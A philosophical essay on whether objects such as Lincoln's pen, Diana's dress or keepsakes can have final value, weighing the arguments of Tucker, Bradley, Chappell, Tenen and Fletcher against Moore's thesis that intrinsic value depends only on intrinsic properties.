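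Their main argument is again about attitudes. I can respect Ann for her courage, but it sounds odd to say I respect the courage. I can rejoice in Ann's happiness, but not in Ann. If an object and a trope call for different responses, and a thing's value consists in the responses it calls for, then the object's value is not the same as the trope's.

Defenders of the reduction can grant all this but read "for its own sake" more strictly. They can say that if we value Ann because of her courage, we value her for the sake of her courage, and so not for her own sake. The same would be true of the pen and its history. They need only claim that the object's value always depends on the trope's, not that the two values are identical or call for the same attitude.

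The stricter reading rests on a confusion between the feature because of which we value something and the thing for whose sake we value it. By the same reasoning, not even a pleasant experience would be good for its own sake. We can value a thing itself for a feature it might not have had. The stricter reading has some appeal because Ann might not have been courageous and Lincoln might have used another pen, so we can seem to value something accidental and not the thing itself. But many intrinsic properties are accidental too. The pen might have had a different nib, and if we valued it for its workmanship, an intrinsicalist would not conclude that we didn't value the pen.

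### Bradley's two concepts

Bradley thinks that in much of this dispute the two sides have different concepts in mind. He distinguishes two concepts of what he calls intrinsic value and names them after Moore and Kant. We use the Moorean concept to rank lives, outcomes and worlds. Value of this sort typically belongs to states of affairs, comes in degrees, can be negative as well as positive, and makes the world better when there is more of it. We use the Kantian concept to say how we ought to treat people and perhaps other things. This kind of value belongs to the people or things themselves, and we respect it without trying to increase it.

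Bradley compares three states: that Jane is mildly happy for ten seconds, that she is extremely happy for ten years, and that she is extremely unhappy for ten years. Jane is equally a part of all three, so her value cannot explain why they differ in value. He concludes that Jane and the states do not get their value from each other.

The example shows that Jane's value cannot be the whole explanation, but it may still be part of one. Someone who thinks Jane matters can say that the second state is best because in it someone who matters does very well. Bradley comes close to this when he says it is plausible that the three states would have no value if Jane had no Kantian value, but he does not take this to mean that the states derive their value from hers.

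Bradley uses the same distinction to answer an argument by Noah Lemos. Lemos imagined a world full of permanently unconscious people and judged that their existence would not be good. He inferred that people are not intrinsically good, since the existence of anything intrinsically good would be good. Bradley replies that this principle is plausible for the Moorean concept but not for the Kantian one, because we might owe unconscious people respect even if their existence doesn't make the world better.

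If the pen has only Kantian value, Kagan's example may be a counterexample to Moore's thesis only for that concept of value, and the thesis may still be true of the other. But the pen doesn't fit the Kantian concept well. Tucker points out that Kantian value, as Anderson understands it, has no degrees, so if a pen had it, it would have as much as a person does. Anyone who thinks the pen has final value surely thinks it has less than a person does. Bradley allows that some Kantians might accept degrees, which would solve the problem but make his two concepts harder to distinguish.

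### Tucker on ends, importance and facts

Tucker (2019) argues that conditionalists have not clearly explained what final value is. He thinks the pen cannot have final value if that means value as an end, because an end is a goal, something a person can try to bring about. A person can bring it about that someone makes the pen or keeps it safe, but cannot bring about the pen itself. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen had already conceded this point about ends. They prefer to call the pen's value *ultimate*, meaning that the pen is not valuable merely because it leads to something else of value.

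Tucker is willing to suppose that objects can have ultimate value. He argues that there would then be two kinds of ultimate value, one for states of affairs and one for objects, and that the second would matter little to value theory. Philosophers want to rank lives, outcomes and worlds, which consist of states of affairs. He asks whether we are supposed to rank pens and coats as well. If the pen's value means only that we should look after it, he thinks that value belongs to the theory of obligation.

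This may be right about what deserves study, but it does not defend Moore's thesis, because even an unimportant counterexample refutes it.

Tucker also has a method for protecting the thesis about states. Whenever a state seems to owe its final value to something outside it, he attributes the value to a wider state that includes the missing condition. If a friendship is good only when it makes the friends happy, the value belongs to their happy friendship. This method works for any condition. If a pen were valuable only on Tuesdays, the wider state would include its being Tuesday. Defended this way, the thesis is compatible with almost any view about which features matter, including the view that history does.

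The 2024 paper raises a different problem, which affects some reductions more than others. Many philosophers think of states of affairs as abstract things, rather like propositions, that exist whether or not they obtain. On that view, if Lincoln's pen burned, the state of affairs that the pen exists would still exist but would no longer obtain. Tucker, following Ross, takes this to be a change in the state's extrinsic properties, so by Moore's own thesis the state would be just as valuable after the fire as before. Tucker avoids this absurdity by holding that only facts are valuable. He takes the fact that the pen exists to be a concrete thing with the pen itself as a constituent, so the fact stops existing when the pen burns.

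Tucker adds that abstract states only represent our lives and relationships, and that it would be backwards to value the representation and not the thing represented. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's cart-before-the-horse complaint is similar. They can accept Tucker's move from the abstract state to the concrete fact and ask why he doesn't also move from the fact to the pen. He answers with the argument about Linus and double counting, so his case against the pen depends on an argument he earlier admitted may not be decisive.

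Conditionalists have yet to explain how to add the values of things to the values of states. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen acknowledge that this might be an overwhelming task, and they don't offer a method. Someone who claims only that we should cherish the pen doesn't need one, but Kagan does, because he suggests that destroying the pen would make the world worse. That raises the question of how much pleasure or knowledge would make up for the loss.

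## Whether the pen is valuable for its own sake

Even if the pen itself is valuable, and not just some fact about it, its value may not be final. Tucker argues in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* (2016) that the pen cannot have final value on any account of final value that conditionalists have offered.

### The argument from "because"

Kagan says that any final value the pen has is due mostly or wholly to its instrumental value. Tucker combines this with the familiar point that a thing has instrumental value because something else is valuable.

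1. If the pen has final value, this is because it was instrumentally valuable.
2. The pen was instrumentally valuable because something else, the freedom of the slaves, is valuable.
3. So if the pen has final value, this is because something else is valuable.

The argument assumes that "because" is transitive, meaning that if A is true because of B, and B because of C, then A is true because of C. Nearly everyone accepts this. In the dissertation *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness* (2017), Tucker mentions some alleged counterexamples but finds them unpersuasive.

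If the conclusion is true, the pen's value is derivative, and so, on the view that Zimmerman and several others hold, the pen is not valuable for its own sake.

Their view still allows one thing to have both kinds of value. Health may be good for its own sake and also good because it leads to happiness, as long as its final value does not come from the value of happiness. Tucker would also make an exception for wholes, so that a holiday can have final value because its days do. Neither point shows that the pen has final value, since the freedom of the slaves is not a part of it.

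The same argument applies to Korsgaard's mink coat, whose value depends on its usefulness. Diana's dress needs a separate argument, since Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say it is valuable just because she owned it. Tucker replies that the dress would have a different value if Diana had been a villain, and concludes that its value depends on the value of her life and actions.

### Fitting care and direct contribution

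A conditionalist might drop the claim that final value is never derivative and explain final value another way. But Tucker thinks the two other accounts that conditionalists favour face the same problem.

On the fitting-attitude account, anything with final value must merit care for its own sake. Tucker takes this to mean that it is fitting to care about the thing, but not because it is fitting to care about something else. If the pen matters because of the good it did, it is fitting to care about the pen because it is fitting to care about the freedom of the slaves, so the pen does not have final value on this account.

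On the other account, a thing has final value only if it contributes *directly* to the value of the world. Tucker draws here on Bradley's 2002 paper *Is Intrinsic Value Conditional?*, which says that a merely instrumental good contributes indirectly, because the value of what it brings about and its relation to that thing "fully explain" its own value. Tucker infers that a thing does not contribute directly if it contributes because something else does. The pen fails this test too if it contributes only because the freedom of the slaves does.

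### Whether the pen's value depends on another value

Conditionalists can resist the first premise by saying that the pen is valuable because Lincoln freed slaves with it, and denying that the goodness of freeing slaves is part of the explanation. Similarly, a pleasant experience is good because it is pleasant, and we need not add that pleasantness is good to explain why.

The villain example does not refute this reply. To imagine Diana as a villain, we have to imagine her doing different things, so the ordinary facts about her life change along with its value. If the dress is then worth less, either change could be the reason.

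The fitting-attitude account allows a similar reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view, which Thomas Scanlon calls "buck-passing", on which the features that make a thing good also make it fitting to value, and its goodness is not a further reason to value it. On this view, what Diana did could explain both why it is fitting to care about her life and why it is fitting to care about her dress, without caring about the dress being fitting because caring about the life is.

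This reply is less natural for the pen. If someone asks why signing the Proclamation made a pen special when signing a routine postal bill would not have, the obvious answer is that freeing slaves was a great good. Kagan himself traces the pen's value to its instrumental value, so Tucker is entitled to hold him to that.

### Whether dependence makes the value derivative

Even if the pen is valuable partly because freedom is, it does not follow that the pen's value merely reflects freedom's. The Encyclopedia distinguishes merely reflected value from value that a means has in its own right. It illustrates reflected value with a chain in which A is good because of B, B because of C, and so on to Z, which is good for its own sake. If only Z is good for its own sake, the earlier links add nothing to the value of the world, and nothing would be lost by reaching Z in fewer steps.

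Lincoln's pen was a link of this kind while he was signing. If he had used another pen, the same people would have gone free and the world would have been no worse. But Kagan's claim is about the pen's value now. A museum fire that destroyed the pen would not return anyone to slavery, so nothing of value would be lost if the pen's value only reflected the value of freedom. Anyone who thinks the fire would be a loss must think the pen has some value of its own.

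The Encyclopedia's distinction does not quite fit the pen, however. On that distinction, a means has value in its own right regardless of the end's value, whereas the pen would presumably be worth less if freedom were worth less. Conditionalists also need it to be possible for one thing's value to depend on another's and still add to the total. Suppose the freedom of the slaves is worth a million and the pen is worth ten. The pen might be worth nothing if freedom were worth nothing, but burning it would still reduce the total by ten.

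Tucker considers a weaker definition that would allow this. Under that definition, a thing's value is derivative if the thing has it *only* because something else has value. He objects that hardly any value would then be derivative. A knife is useful partly because of its shape and the laws of nature, so even its instrumental value would not be derivative.

He is right about that definition, but Bradley's word "fully" suggests a better one. We could call a thing's value derivative when the value of something else, and the thing's relation to it, fully explain that value. A knife's value is derivative in this sense, because the value of sliced bread and the knife's ability to slice it fully explain why the knife is worth having. The value of freedom and the pen's part in bringing it about explain why the pen was worth having in 1863, but they don't explain why anyone should mind losing it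 now.

Tucker's dissertation discusses another proposal, on which an object contributes directly unless it causes something that completely accounts for its contribution. He objects that, strictly speaking, only events and states of affairs are causes, so every object that contributes at all would contribute directly. But we can instead consider the effects of events that involve the object. When the knife cuts the loaf, that event produces sliced bread, which accounts for the knife's contribution. No present or future effect of the pen accounts for the loss Kagan has in mind.

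### Loving what is good

We can also test Tucker's argument on a less controversial good than the pen. Many philosophers, including Thomas Hurka, think that loving what is good is itself good. Suppose Anna is delighted that her brother has recovered from an illness. Her delight seems good for its own sake, partly because his recovery is good. If she were delighted that he was getting worse, her delight would be bad. But if Anna's delight is good because something else is good, then by Tucker's reasoning it has only derivative value.

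Tucker could appeal to his exception for wholes and say that the final value belongs to a whole that includes Anna's delight and her brother's recovery. But suppose the hospital has mixed up its records and her brother is still ill. Anna's delight still seems a good response to the news, although there is no recovery for the whole to include. Tucker could say instead that her delight is good because it is delight at someone's getting well, without mentioning that getting well is good. But then a conditionalist can say that the pen is valuable because it was used to free the slaves, without mentioning that freeing them was good.

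The test shows only that Tucker's argument would also count against the final value of things other than relics. It is not decisive, because someone who thinks pleasure is the only final good can accept that the love of good things has no further final value.

Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014) describes a view of goodness that would avoid the problem. On this view, the goodness of a state is the portion of the world's goodness located in it, whatever that goodness depends on. For example, if pleasure is good only when a morally virtuous person feels it, the goodness could still be located in the pleasure even though it depends on the person's virtue. Likewise, Anna's delight could be good in itself even though its goodness depends partly on the recovery.

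### Chappell on the kind of care

Richard Chappell makes a related reply in a blog post, *Final Value and Fitting Attitudes* (2016). He thinks Tucker has shown only that philosophers have formulated the fitting-attitude account badly. On his view, whether a thing has final value depends on what kind of care it merits, not on why it merits that care. If it is fitting to want the pen to survive, and not merely as a means to something else, the pen has final value. The history of emancipation may explain why this attitude is fitting.

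A commenter on the post objected that we can want things non-instrumentally without thinking they are valuable for their own sake. For example, a patient may want an x-ray to show no broken bone because that would be a sign of health. The result does not cause the bone to be healthy, but nobody would say the result is valuable for its own sake.

Chappell replied that he had in mind wanting something as an end, and that the pen differs from the x-ray in two ways. The pen is irreplaceable, unlike the x-ray, which any equally informative sign could replace. Our interest in the pen also goes beyond our interest in the events it was part of, while we have no reason to care about the x-ray beyond our reason to care about health. He thinks we should therefore be upset if hoodlums destroyed the pen, but that it wouldn't be a desecration to throw away an old x-ray.

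The second difference is the important one because it distinguishes value that merely reflects another value from value that adds to it. But Chappell's reply assumes that the pen merits this further interest, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that. His main example, wanting the pen to go on existing, is also compatible with intrinsicalism, since an intrinsicalist will say that the thing we want is a state of affairs.

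Replaceability is a less reliable test of whether someone values a thing for its own sake. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, imagines that Candace has lost a ring that her partner received from a grandmother. No other ring will do, because only this one makes her partner feel connected with the past. But Candace wants it back only for her partner's sake. Conversely, a person can enjoy hearing a song on the radio for its own sake and be just as happy to hear it again later.

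Tenen proposes looking at a person's reasons. If she values a thing only for the sake of something else, all her reasons for protecting it, seeking it out and so on depend on wanting it to help cause that other thing or be part of it. If some of her reasons don't depend on such a wish, she also values the thing for its own sake. A curator may protect the pen simply because Lincoln signed the Proclamation with it. She is not trying to bring about emancipation, so by this test she values the pen for its own sake, even if her reason derives from the value of what Lincoln did. But Kagan needs her attitude to be *fitting*, and Tenen's test does not settle whether it is.

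### Tucker's diagnosis

If the pen has no final value, Tucker needs to explain why so many philosophers have thought it does. He blames two mistakes, one of which is to assume that whatever is valuable, but not merely as a means, must be valuable as an end. The x-ray is a counterexample, and so is a good toaster, since being good *as a toaster* is neither value as a means nor value as an end. In his 2019 paper, Tucker adds that if "final" meant only "non-instrumental", final value would be a jumble of unrelated values and would not deserve a central place in the theory of value.

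The other mistake is to treat "valued" and "valuable" as synonyms. Some people love what others hate, so if loving a thing as an end made it good and hating it made it bad, the same thing would be both good and bad as an end. This complaint is fair to Korsgaard's wish list. It is less fair to Kagan, who says that we could *reasonably* value the pen for its own sake, because people can disagree about the pen without all of them being reasonable.

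Tucker thinks the pen has *sentimental value* rather than final value. Roughly, a thing has sentimental value if it can evoke our sentiments, as an old trophy or a letter from a friend can. This value is relative, because the letter may be valuable only for the person who received it, whereas final value is supposed to be impartial. Sentimental value isn't instrumental either, since the letter may have it without bringing about anything worth having. Tucker says Lincoln's pen seems to have impartial value only because Lincoln matters to so many people.

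The switched labels are a problem for this diagnosis. The twin moves museum visitors, while Lincoln's pen lies in a drawer and moves nobody. If sentimental value is just the power to evoke feelings, the twin seems to have plenty of it. But visitors who learned of the switch would say they had been admiring the wrong pen. Tucker could reply that their feelings were really about Lincoln's pen, and that only a thing with the right history can have this value. The value would then depend on whether the feelings suit the object as well as on what evokes them, which brings it closer to the value Kagan describes.

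### Fletcher on keepsakes

Fletcher (2009), in *Sentimental Value*, argues that sentimental value is a kind of final value. He defines sentimental value as the value a thing has for its own sake because of certain relational properties, such as having belonged to a friend, relative or lover, or having been part of a significant experience. Sentiments give rise to this value, but it can outlast them. For example, a place can keep its sentimental value for a former couple who have become indifferent to each other.

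"For its own sake" is part of Fletcher's definition, so the real question is whether anything has this sort of value. His main opponents think that keepsakes are only a means to pleasure, comfort or happy memories. He has several arguments against them:

- **Replacement.** A man may refuse to exchange a treasured sweater for something that would give him slightly more pleasure, and his refusal seems reasonable. He might accept a very large amount of pleasure for it, but this shows only that he cares about more than one thing.
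- **Regret.** If he does make the exchange, he can reasonably regret losing the sweater. There would be nothing to regret if the sweater were only a means to pleasure, since he would simply have more of the same good.
- **Painful keepsakes.** People often cherish the belongings of someone who has died, even when they know that they would be less unhappy without them.

These arguments make it hard to believe that keepsakes are valuable only as means. Tucker agrees that they are not valuable only as means, but denies that their value is therefore final. He thinks Fletcher overlooked the possibility of a third kind of value. Tenen prefers to start with two broad ways of valuing, for a thing's own sake and for the sake of something else, and to add a third only if these are inadequate. His test suggests that these two ways are adequate for heirlooms. A woman may cherish a bowl simply because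 her grandmother made it, and not only because it reminds her of her grandmother.

Tucker's other reason for denying that sentimental value is final is that it is relative to persons. Tenen reports a proposal by Rønnow-Rasmussen that would allow a value to be both final and relative to persons. If Candace valued the ring for its own sake, but did so because she loves her partner, the ring could have what Rønnow-Rasmussen calls *personal* final value. But Tucker points out that such value would not threaten Moore's thesis, which was about impartial value.

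The pen's value could be impartial even if Fletcher is right about keepsakes. On his definition, the pen has no sentimental value for visitors who never knew Lincoln. But it belongs with Shakespeare's quill, war memorials and historical documents, which he includes in a wider class of things that have final value because of their connection with significant people and events.

Ordinary attitudes give modest support to Fletcher's classification. Nobody thinks a stranger is missing something if he feels nothing for a widow's keepsakes, but many people would think that someone who used Lincoln's pen as kindling had failed to appreciate what it was. The support is only modest because people who care about Lincoln are bound to find indifference to his pen strange.

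### What Tucker sets aside

Tucker criticizes the use of familiar examples to defend conditionalism, but he acknowledges that there may be other ways to defend it. He cites Dale Dorsey's *Intrinsic Value and the Supervenience Principle* (2012) but sets it aside because it argues from the concept of final value and not from particular cases. In the same year Dorsey published *Can Instrumental Value Be Intrinsic?*, on the question that Kagan's stronger claim raises.

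Tucker also concedes that his argument may not apply to O'Neill's untouched wilderness, or to some of Kagan's other examples. The wilderness owes its value to an absence, not to some other good. Tucker is confident he could handle such cases differently, but he does not try to in this paper.

He might say the wilderness is valuable because human interference would have been bad. But someone can value a wilderness for being untouched without thinking there is anything bad about a footpath. Moore's thesis is about *all* final value, so if the wilderness has final value because nobody has touched it, the thesis is false whether or not Tucker is right about the pen.
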